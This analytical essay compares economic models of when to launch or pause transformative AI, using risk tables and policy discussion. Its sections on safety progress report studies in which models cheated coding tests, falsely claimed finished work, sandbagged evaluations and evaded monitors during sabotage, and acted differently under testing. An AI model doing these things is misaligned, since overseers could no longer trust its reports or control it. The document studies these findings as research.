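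Faster progress slows the later stages because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. It also makes a short delay less harmful, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. The effect is especially strong in the example because 3.8% growth is close to the planner's 4% discount rate. A permanent loss that grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of 500 times its first year's amount, compared with 71 times if it grows by 2.6%. The model does not work for growth above the discount rate, so it cannot be applied directly to the 10% or 30% growth in the other papers. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, and there faster progress is a reason to switch sooner.

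The case for waiting depends on being able to learn about a technology without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about its harms at the same rate however many sectors have adopted it. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024) questions this assumption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess until firms deploy it, in which case slowing down makes no sense. He makes an exception for deployments that nobody can reverse, which would include any that led to extinction, because learning about a harm is of little use once it is too late to act.

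Private firms would switch to AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order, with the most harmful uses spreading first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. A single tax on all uses would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged, so the paper also considers banning AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

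### What the planners control

The four models differ in where the danger comes from and in what a delay can achieve.

| Model | Source of the danger | Effect of waiting | Everyone except the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Running AI, or adopting it once | None on the danger | Follow the planner's choice |
| Houlden | Running AI | Lowers the danger each year | Follow the planner's choice |
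| Growiec and Prettner | AI taking over decisions | Not an option | Follow the planner's choice |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Misuse that may be irreversible | Reveals whether the danger is real | Firms adopt too early unless regulated |

In Houlden's model, a pause makes the AI safer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay doesn't change how dangerous the technology is, but it helps the planner find out whether to use it. A real pause could do both, as in Bostrom's model with repeated tests. It could also do neither, if safety researchers made no progress and the danger gave no warning.

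Jones, Houlden, and Growiec and Prettner all treat a decision to stop as final and universal. Jones sets aside how anyone could shut AI down. Growiec and Prettner warn that the real decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually willing to gamble and may feel pressure from rivals. Their calculations still use a single planner.

Only Acemoglu and Lensman let firms make choices. Their firms respond to taxes and to news about the danger, but the technology improves at the same speed whatever firms or governments do. In all four models, society never spends more on safety as AI advances and people become richer or more frightened. Jones considered that possibility in a later paper. The models also assume that no other country keeps the AI running after the planner switches it off. If one did, Jones's planner, who refuses AI at a yearly risk of 2%, would give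 up the growth and still face the risk.

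## How fast waiting makes AI safer, and how dangerous the wait is

If only humanity's survival counts, the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the background hazard and r is the rate of safety progress. The table gives this threshold for three values of each.

| Background hazard | Launch risk falls by 2% a year | Launch risk falls by 10% a year | Launch risk falls by 30% a year |
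|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 4.7% | 0.94% | 0.28% |
| 0.5% a year | 19.8% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 1% a year | 33.1% | 8.7% | 2.7% |

In these examples, launching transformative AI today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If waiting carries a hazard of 0.5% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, the world should wait until launch risk falls to 4.5%, which takes about seven and a half years. If the hazard is 1% and research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold for launching is 33%, so an immediate launch is safer than any wait. If the hazard is 0.1% and research removes 30% each year, the best wait is ten years, and launch risk is then below 0.3%.

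As a rule of thumb, when both risks are small, waiting lowers total risk as long as launch risk is greater than the background risk that would build up over 1/r years. That period is about 50 years if research removes 2% of launch risk a year, nine or ten years at 10%, and less than three at 30%.

### Time, effort and access to better systems

Guesses about the rate of safety progress vary widely. McAleese's guess works out to about 2% in the first year, while Gan's 8.3% a month works out to about 65% a year. Bostrom uses illustrative rates from 2% to 70% a year.

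McAleese describes two ways to estimate how fast waiting makes AI safer. One can estimate a single year's progress and extrapolate, or estimate how long the whole problem will take and work backwards. His own figures, one point a year and 50 years in total, are the same guess expressed in both ways, so neither is evidence for the other.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes launch risk fall. Waiting does not solve technical problems by itself, so how fast the risk falls depends on how much research people do and which systems they can study. More researchers can work on more subproblems at once, although McAleese notes that each may achieve less as the field grows.

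AI may soon supply much of the effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold fellowships. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

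The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect performance on three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not targeted. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

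Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Even with a generous allowance for luck, a safety budget can probably buy much more of this kind of research than it could a few years ago.

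Running more agents may not produce many more ideas, though. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Scores kept rising within these narrow approaches, but all the agents might have failed on a problem that needed a different one.

A halt at the frontier would leave safety researchers with no stronger systems to study, which matters if their work needs the most capable ones. The experiment suggests that they can do useful work on weaker systems. The agents repaired small models, with about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its safety training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution brought the model to 65% on a simulated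 audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

However, the agents ran on recent, highly capable models. A pause in 2022 would have prevented this research, but a pause today would allow it to continue if existing models stayed in use.

Access to stronger systems probably matters most for faults that nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may first appear in frontier models, or be too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test. McAleese writes that researchers who guess wrongly about the design of future AI may spend years on irrelevant experiments. For known faults, the case for needing frontier models now looks weaker than it did when McAleese wrote.

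### Why test results do not give the rate

Chen and colleagues measured how often particular models flatter, deceive or obey harmful requests, but nobody knows how much of the risk of launching transformative AI comes from faults like these.

Suppose launch risk is 20%, half from faults that researchers can measure and half from faults they can't. If research cuts the first part by 60% a year and the second by 2% a year, launch risk falls by 31% in the first year. Extrapolating that rate would give a launch risk of about 3% after five years, but the true figure would be about 9%, almost all of it from the faults researchers can't measure.

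Progress could slow in this way even without hidden faults. The agents tried hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and each experiment on such behaviour would take far longer. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers can't measure a dangerous system's safety by deploying it and counting the catastrophes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute point out that researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much it reveals about the system they are assessing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead to convincing but badly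 wrong safety assessments even if the AI doing the research had no hidden aims.

Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe system passes every test while a dangerous one passes any given test 20% of the time. If five tests are independent, a system that passes them all has a 0.03% chance of being dangerous. If the tests share a blind spot, so that any system that passes one passes the rest, the chance is 17%. A government that wrongly assumed the tests were independent would think it had met even the strictest threshold in the table above.

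Bowkis and colleagues expect that using AIs as researchers will make this problem worse. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and training them to win human approval tends to leave in place the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Their case is mostly theoretical, but they cite some worrying behaviour in current models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. But they had fixed benchmarks and a monitor that read the code, and much of alignment research has no such checks.

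Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that this had become more common over the previous year, and that test results before deployment do not reliably predict risk afterwards. They also describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly, which an outside observer could easily have mistaken for progress.

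GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that a model can improve on one measure of safety while getting worse on another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, had become harder to monitor. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

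OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. The halving in the number of flags is therefore probably good news, but a lower count is weaker evidence when the model has become better at avoiding detection. No formula can calculate the change in launch risk from these two findings.

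Monitoring could get even harder. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that repeatedly passes information through the same layers of the network. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

Such changes in design are a problem for the timing models, which assume that launch risk only falls while people wait. A halt at the frontier avoids this problem, but if AI development continues during the wait, developers will eventually launch a different system from the one they could launch today. Suppose each year's research removes 10% of launch risk, but each year's advances in capability make the system 5% more likely to cause a catastrophe. Launch risk then falls by only 5.5% a year, and it would rise if the percentages were reversed.

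### The danger from everything else

Ord's 2020 figures are still the usual starting point for the background hazard. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) reports his overall estimate. Excluding AI leaves a risk of about 7.4% over the century, or a little under 0.08% a year. Most of that comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and historical records are little help in estimating either.

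Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him saying that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". That is a wide margin for choosing a launch date. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, a background hazard of 0.08% gives a threshold of about 0.7%, and a hazard ten times as high gives almost 7%.

In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war. Neither change much alters the danger of waiting. Even if the nuclear risk were ten times his original estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century, the background hazard would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points a year. Pandemics matter more, and Ord saw changes in both directions, because COVID-19 exposed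 weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced lower numbers. It encouraged specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to persuade one another. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these come to about 0.08% and 0.013% a year. They include the risk from AI, so the background hazard must be lower still, but they exclude existential catastrophes other than extinction.

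The same groups gave a 20% and a 9% chance of a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These higher figures should not go into the formula unadjusted, because humanity could recover from most such disasters, though one might still leave it less able to handle the arrival of advanced AI.

All these estimates put the average background hazard near or below 0.1% a year, the top row of the threshold table. Reaching 0.5% or 1% would take a new source of danger, and existing AI is an obvious candidate.

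### What existing AI adds to the wait

OpenAI classifies Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same abilities to repair software, and Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

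In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This precaution does not show that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. They also point out that once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it and users can easily remove its safeguards. A pause on new models would leave those already released in circulation.

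Neither danger comes with an estimated probability of existential catastrophe. A cyberattack would have to set off something much larger, such as a great war, to threaten humanity's survival. Misuse of AI would need to have roughly a 1 in 240 chance of causing existential catastrophe every year to raise the hazard from 0.08% to 0.5% a year. The evidence is too thin to establish or rule out a risk that high.

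Bostrom worries that systems close to AGI could make the wait more dangerous. He doubts that better medicine would offset this danger quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. This is plausible for the first few years, but defences also improve with time, so a dangerous period might pass.

A rising background hazard shortens the best wait and makes waiting too long more dangerous. Suppose launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. If the background hazard stays at 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years, and total risk is about 4%. If the hazard starts at 0.1% but doubles every five years, the best wait is just under 13 years, and total risk is 8.5%. Someone who waited 29 years in this second case, expecting a steady hazard, would face a total risk of 33%, compared with 20% for launching at once.

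How fast the hazard rises depends on the kind of delay. During a general slowdown, developers keep releasing stronger models, so misuse of those models becomes more dangerous throughout the wait. Under a halt, the danger grows only as existing models spread and people find new uses for them, and it may shrink as defenders catch up. This is a reason to prefer a halt if the wait will be long.

### Which combinations favour delay

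Estimates of the danger from AI itself range from near zero to near certainty. McAleese cites two older surveys of experts. In one, published in 2014, respondents put the chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 18% on average. In the other, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. More recently, the AI Futures Project put the risk at 75% if a leading company proceeds at full speed, and Gan uses this figure. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain.

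Debate has done little to narrow the range. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the tournament's 169 participants barely converged in their forecasts and disagreed most about AI. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that some experts still considered human extinction from a loss of control over AI plausible, while others dismissed it. The same researchers judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control, but their evidence ended in December 2025, before Astra.

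The next table shows the best wait, in years, for several levels of launch risk today.

| Background hazard | Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk today 2% | Risk today 10% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2% | none | 37 | 117 | 146 |
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 7 | 22 | 38 | 43 |
| 0.1% a year | 30% | 6 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 1% a year | 2% | none | none | 20 | 50 |
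| 1% a year | 10% | none | 1.4 | 17 | 22 |
| 1% a year | 30% | none | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Launching at once is best when today's launch risk is low and either the background hazard is high or safety progress is slow. When the launch risk is 50% or more, waiting is better for every combination in the table, and the best wait is often decades long.

A low estimate of AI risk does not by itself favour speed. The rule of thumb depends on the ratio of launch risk to background hazard, and people who think AI is fairly safe often expect little risk from other sources too. Suppose AI accounts for half of the extinction risk that a forecaster expects by 2100. Launch risk then equals about 78 years of background risk, so waiting lowers total risk if research removes more than about 1.3% of launch risk a year. This threshold is the same whether the forecaster's total is 6%, the specialists' median, or 1%,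 the superforecasters' median. If AI accounts for only a quarter of the total, research has to remove about 4% a year. On Ord's figures, less than 1% a year is enough.

These comparisons use a forecast for the whole century as if it were the risk of launching today. Such forecasts include the chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2100, and the safety work that people will do before it arrives. The risk of launching today should therefore be higher than the forecast, which strengthens the case for waiting. That case would be weaker if AI itself is raising the background hazard, or if safety research mostly improves test scores rather than safety.

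The disagreement about AI risk matters much more for people now alive, because ordinary deaths replace the background hazard, and most forecasters roughly agree on how many there will be. At the current death rate of 0.78% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours at least a short wait only if research reduces the remaining risk fast enough. The required reduction is about half each year if the launch risk is 1%, about 6% if it is 10%, and less than 1% if it is 50%.

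## The objection that the models hold everyone's response fixed

The best waits in the tables above depend on two rates, the background hazard and the rate of safety progress. Most of the models assume that the pace of AI changes neither. But the rate of safety progress depends on how much governments spend on safety, how many safety researchers companies hire, and whether voters care, and AI progress can affect all three. If rapid progress frightens people into taking precautions, a slowdown may delay those precautions as well as the danger.

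### Two routes from pace to risk

Call the pace of AI development v, and let x stand for precaution, meaning the laws, safety spending and restraint in place. Total risk R depends on both, and precaution may itself depend on pace. A small change in pace then has the effect

dR/dv = ∂R/∂v + (∂R/∂x) × (dx/dv)

or, in words,

total effect = direct effect + (effect of precaution on risk) × (effect of pace on precaution)

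A fixed-response model sets the last factor to zero, which leaves only the direct effect.

More precaution presumably lowers risk, so the sign of the missing term depends on whether faster progress brings more precaution or less. Speeding up is safer than a fixed-response model implies if it brings more, and more dangerous if it brings less, perhaps because legislators have less time or investors have more money at stake. A fixed-response model can therefore misjudge how much a slowdown helps and, if the missing term is large enough, whether it helps at all, but the objection doesn't favour either side.

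Modellers can hold precaution fixed by date, as Binder and McAleese do, or by level of technology, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do in their simplest model. The choice affects how the total divides between the two terms, but not the total. Below, "direct effect" means the effect with precaution fixed by date. For example, laws and safety budgets in 2035 would be the same however advanced AI is by then.

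A model can also treat a response as a constant. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan starts from an estimate that if frontier development in the leading country halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. The model therefore allows 12 months of delay, and "the rival itself is outside the model". A real rival might react to the halt by speeding up or by stopping too.

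### Who has made the objection

One version of this objection appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Häggström (2014) lays it out step by step in a blog post. Suppose a technology is very dangerous, and serious preparation for it begins only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts earlier takes longer to succeed, because the supporting technology is less advanced. That leaves more time for preparation, so the effort should start immediately. The size of the danger, which seemed a reason to go slowly, "ends up, on this line of thinking, as a reason for the opposite conclusion". Bostrom was illustrating how political reality complicates such reasoning.

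This argument was about when to start, and AI companies started long ago. Once the effort is under way, the same premises support going slowly, because they imply that a long interval between the start of serious preparation and the launch is valuable. If serious preparation still hasn't begun, then the large research effort so far has not been enough to trigger it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same distinction in their model. Acceleration changes risk directly, through the speed of technological growth, but "with policy, an acceleration also affects cumulative risk indirectly". The indirect effect comes from a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. They assume the planner chooses well, and concede that under worse policy the benefit of acceleration may be "reduced or even overturned".

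Forum writers disagree about whether responses to faster progress raise or lower risk. AI Impacts lists, among opinions its author had heard, the view that fast progress now is safer because it changes how progress goes later. That response comes from the technology's path, not from fear. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a LessWrong post, describes a world where AI earns so much money that there is "too much political opposition to slowing down", and people wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In that scenario, progress reduces precaution, and a fixed-response model would understate the case for early delay.

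Many people expect that a disaster small enough to survive would make politicians act. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* explains why its writer, who once assumed that "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up," now doubts that they would. One reason is that political groups get their news from such different sources that they no longer agree on what has happened.

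### An alarm that a slowdown postpones

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers plan to launch on a set date, when launch risk will be 20%. A visible alarm, such as an accident that people survive, occurs some time before that date. Until the alarm, safety research reduces launch risk at a continuous rate of 2% a year. Afterwards, governments and companies take the danger seriously, and the rate rises to 20% a year. The background hazard is 1% a year throughout.

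Suppose a slowdown delays the launch by three years. The table leaves out the background hazard of the original schedule, which the world faces in every case.

| Three-year slowdown | Launch risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Before the alarm, which then comes three years later | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| After the alarm | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Before the alarm, which still comes on its original date | 11.0% | 13.6% |

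In the second row, the world gets three more years of slow research. Launch risk falls to 20% × exp(−0.06), or 18.8%, but the background hazard over those years brings total risk to 1 − exp(−0.03) × (1 − 0.188), or 21.2%. If the slowdown comes after the alarm, the same three years multiply launch risk by exp(−0.6), reducing it to 11%.

The last row gives the direct effect of an early slowdown, which is the only effect a fixed-response model includes. If the alarm kept its original date, the slowdown would add three years to the productive period after the alarm and cut total risk by 6.4 percentage points. But the slowdown also postpones the alarm, which replaces those three productive years with three slow ones and adds 7.6 points, so total risk rises by 1.2 points.

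An early slowdown raises total risk only if the background hazard is above about 0.5% a year. At 0.1%, which is closer to most estimates, an early slowdown lowers total risk from 20% to 19.1%, and a late one lowers it to 11.2%. At that rate, accounting for the response removes about nine-tenths of the benefit of early delay.

That small benefit would be easy to lose. Three years of research before the alarm remove as much launch risk as three and a half months of research after it. An early slowdown would therefore do more harm than good if it used up the public's patience and shortened a later pause by four months.

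Someone who doubts that an alarm will ever come might still want to slow down early. Suppose the world can slow AI only once, for three years, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and launch risk is 20% with or without an alarm. Saving the slowdown until after an alarm is then better if the chance of an alarm is more than about 11%. But this assumes that the alarm comes in time and makes research ten times as productive, and MIRI's treaty drafters doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

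Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause relies on a similar jump in safety progress. But he attributes the jump to researchers' access to the finished system, so it would happen even if nobody else were alarmed.

Suppose instead that institutions prepare at a steady pace whatever AI does, so that launch risk falls by 10% a year throughout. There is no alarm to postpone, so a three-year slowdown lowers total risk to 17.3% whether it comes early or late. The slowdown reduces total risk as long as launch risk falls by more than about 4.3% a year. If the background hazard rises as AI improves, an early slowdown is better than a late one, because the world spends the extra years in the safer period. With a hazard of 0.1% a year now and 1% later, an early slowdown gives a total risk of 15.1%.

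### What precaution responds to

The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on what makes people more careful. If they respond to capability, as in the alarm example, a slowdown postpones the response, and the most valuable time to slow down is after people have seen what AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security and safety policy on demonstrations of capability, and notes that demonstration, deployment and wider social change may come at different times. A pause after a convincing demonstration but before deployment would give people more time to act on the alarm without delaying it.

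More capable AI could also make governments less able to respond. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that deploying human-level AI might disrupt political institutions and leave them unprepared for further progress. If so, precaution would rise with capability up to a point and then fall, and the best time for a slowdown would be just before that point.

If precaution depends on elapsed time, every year of delay means better preparation for each level of AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes something like this, with each policymaker moving through a pipeline before taking AI risk seriously. But more preparation doesn't always make delay worthwhile. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives a case in which safety knowledge grows steadily with calendar time and slower development still raises risk. All the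 danger in that case comes from having AI in use. Apart from the effect of safety knowledge, the danger is the same at every level of capability, and it ends when AI reaches the final level, so slowing down only adds months of exposure.

If people respond to harm, the kind of slowdown matters. Harm comes from systems already in use, so if only frontier development halts, harm and the pressure to act can keep building while nobody develops anything more dangerous. A general slowdown would postpone both the harm and the response. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* predicts that job losses, deepfakes, fraud and danger to children will turn the public against AI. But laws that address those harms might do nothing to prevent a loss of control, and a company that prevented small accidents might also prevent the alarm that would have led to stricter rules.

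In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner spends more on safety as society becomes richer, so a slowdown that reduced growth would also postpone safety spending. The LessWrong post about AI takeover suggests that wealth can have the opposite effect when it goes to people who profit from AI and oppose restraint. The outcome may depend on whether AI enriches the public or mainly the industry.

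These explanations are hard to tell apart because capability, time, harm and wealth have all increased together. According to the post on political will, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Any of the four could explain that growth. Separating them would require a period in which time passed but AI did not advance, or a comparison between countries that had suffered different amounts of harm from the same systems.

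### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table sorts them by whose response would cause the harm.

| Whose response | How a pause or a campaign for one could backfire |
|---|---|
| The public | People find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one. |
| | Warnings go unheeded, no disaster follows, and people stop listening to those who gave them. |
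| | A recession makes people gloomy and more inclined to fight over limited resources. |
| | Some campaigners turn to extremism, and polarisation makes careful policy impossible. |
| Governments | Officials write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. |
| | An exemption for national security moves AI into the military, with less oversight and more destructive uses. |
| | Enforcement creates a powerful control apparatus and pushes society towards totalitarianism. |
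| | A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban. |
| AI developers | Work moves underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. |
| | Leading companies close ranks, play down the risk and sideline safety researchers. |
| Rival states | The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies competition. |
| | States cheat on an agreement, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict. |
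| Nobody's | The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers. |
| | Chips and algorithms continue to improve and create an overhang. |

Only the last two, longer exposure and an overhang, could appear in a model that holds everyone's response fixed. Longer exposure is the background hazard in the timing models, and an overhang builds up because chip makers and algorithm researchers carry on as before.

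Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and a long list of things that could go wrong doesn't show that they probably will. He allows that even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, by making extra money for safety research look like an acceptable compromise or by prompting people to prepare. One reader of the forum version thought that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but that a pause in 2026 probably wouldn't. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI on the danger of a permanent ban. Bensinger accepts that the world could overshoot but thinks this risk is "far smaller than the risk of undershooting".

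Which of these dangers matters most depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause.

When the leading developer pauses by using up its lead, the result depends on its competitors, since the pause ends once one of them catches up. Bostrom likes this kind of pause partly because it is unlikely to become permanent. If the case for more precautions were very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps with encouragement from its government. But in Gan's model of competing companies, when one company slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

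A moratorium imposed by one government can last longer, and its effects depend on officials, voters and regulated companies. Bostrom thinks officials are more likely to lift it on time if they adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Rules that allowed deployment once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he suspects officials would struggle to define the standards precisely enough.

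The effect of an international prohibition depends on how rival states behave. If it covered every frontier project and inspectors could verify compliance, it might avoid the shift to military development that a national exemption would encourage. But it would also leave nowhere for AI development to continue, which would make a permanent ban more likely, and the enforcement system might grow into a global tyranny. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as dangerous systems came within reach, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

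### The defence of simple models

Bostrom accepts much of the objection. His models treat timing "as if the world had a knob for different dates", but nobody has full control and people want different things. The best date may be out of reach, and trying to reach it could lead to a worse one. He discusses this under the heading "theory of second best", the idea from economics that if one condition for the ideal outcome cannot be met, moving closer to the ideal in other respects may make things worse.

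Simple models can still show one trade-off clearly. Bostrom says that assuming a single launch date makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects the lessons to carry over to a more gradual deployment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim only "two limited lessons" for their model of transition risk: acceleration can still raise or lower risk when policy responds, and the response can change whether it raises or lowers risk. No one could estimate the missing term without such models. The alarm example uses the same formula for total risk as these models and changes only the assumption about when safety progress speeds up.

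This is a good defence of a model that isn't used to recommend policy, but not of policy advice based on the model. Bostrom says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, yet he suggests using it to judge measures that would slow AI as a side effect, such as chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. To know whether that side effect is welcome, a government needs to know the measure's total effect, including how others respond. An export restriction might slow AI but provoke a rival state to spend more on it, and a law restricting layoffs might slow AI but prevent the job losses that would have alarmed voters.

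A different reply is that nobody can predict responses well enough to include them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further, arguing that the long-run effects of changing AI's pace are too uncertain to count at all, so people should judge AI by the standard tools they use for other policies. But uncertainty about how people will respond doesn't remove the direct effect. If precaution is as likely to rise with the pace of AI as to fall, zero may be a reasonable average for the missing response term. A fixed-response model then gives a rough best estimate, with a much wider margin of error than its tables suggest. Zero is the wrong value if there is evidence that the response usually goes one way.

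## Whether richer societies buy more safety

If faster technological progress usually leads people to take more precautions, models that hold precautions fixed overstate the risk of speeding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this response. Technology makes people richer, and richer people will give up more to stay alive.

Aschenbrenner first modelled this idea in his 2019 draft, where workers and scientists can move between making consumer goods and making the world safer. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay in which he argued that faster growth makes people value life more sooner, so "society shifts resources to safety sooner". The joint paper of 2024 keeps this idea but ties danger to technology instead of consumption. The abstract of the December 2025 version still lists growing wealth as one of two indirect ways technology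 can lower risk, along with faster technological solutions.

### A planner who can pay for safety

In the 2024 model, A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. A planner chooses x, the share of this potential consumption that people keep, so a lower x means more precaution. People might give up the rest to pay for services such as pandemic detection, or because the planner bans profitable but dangerous methods of production. The hazard rate is

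δ = constant × A^α × x^β

α measures how steeply the hazard rises with technology if x stays the same, and β measures how steeply it falls as people give up consumption. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, halving x cuts it by three-quarters, and giving up the first tenth of consumption cuts it by 19%.

The model requires β to be greater than α. This condition lets society lower the hazard as technology advances by holding consumption constant and putting all the extra capacity into safety. With the simulation's values, doubling technology at constant consumption halves the hazard. If β were no greater than α, people could avoid an eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

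Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not show that β is greater than α for AI. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a richer society may be willing to pay for safety but unable to buy it.

### Why the danger rises and then falls

The planner compares the value of a little more consumption with the value of a little more safety. At first people are poor enough that consumption matters more, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises as technology advances.

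Later, the planner starts giving up consumption and balances the two. Raising consumption C by 1% adds C^(1−γ)/100 to utility, where γ is again the number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. It also raises the hazard by β per cent, at a cost of βδV/100, where V is the value of civilisation's future to the planner. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV)

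If γ is above 1, each further 1% of consumption is worth less than the last, so the numerator of this fraction shrinks as people get richer. V rises towards a ceiling because utility is bounded above. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, and the area under the hazard curve is finite.

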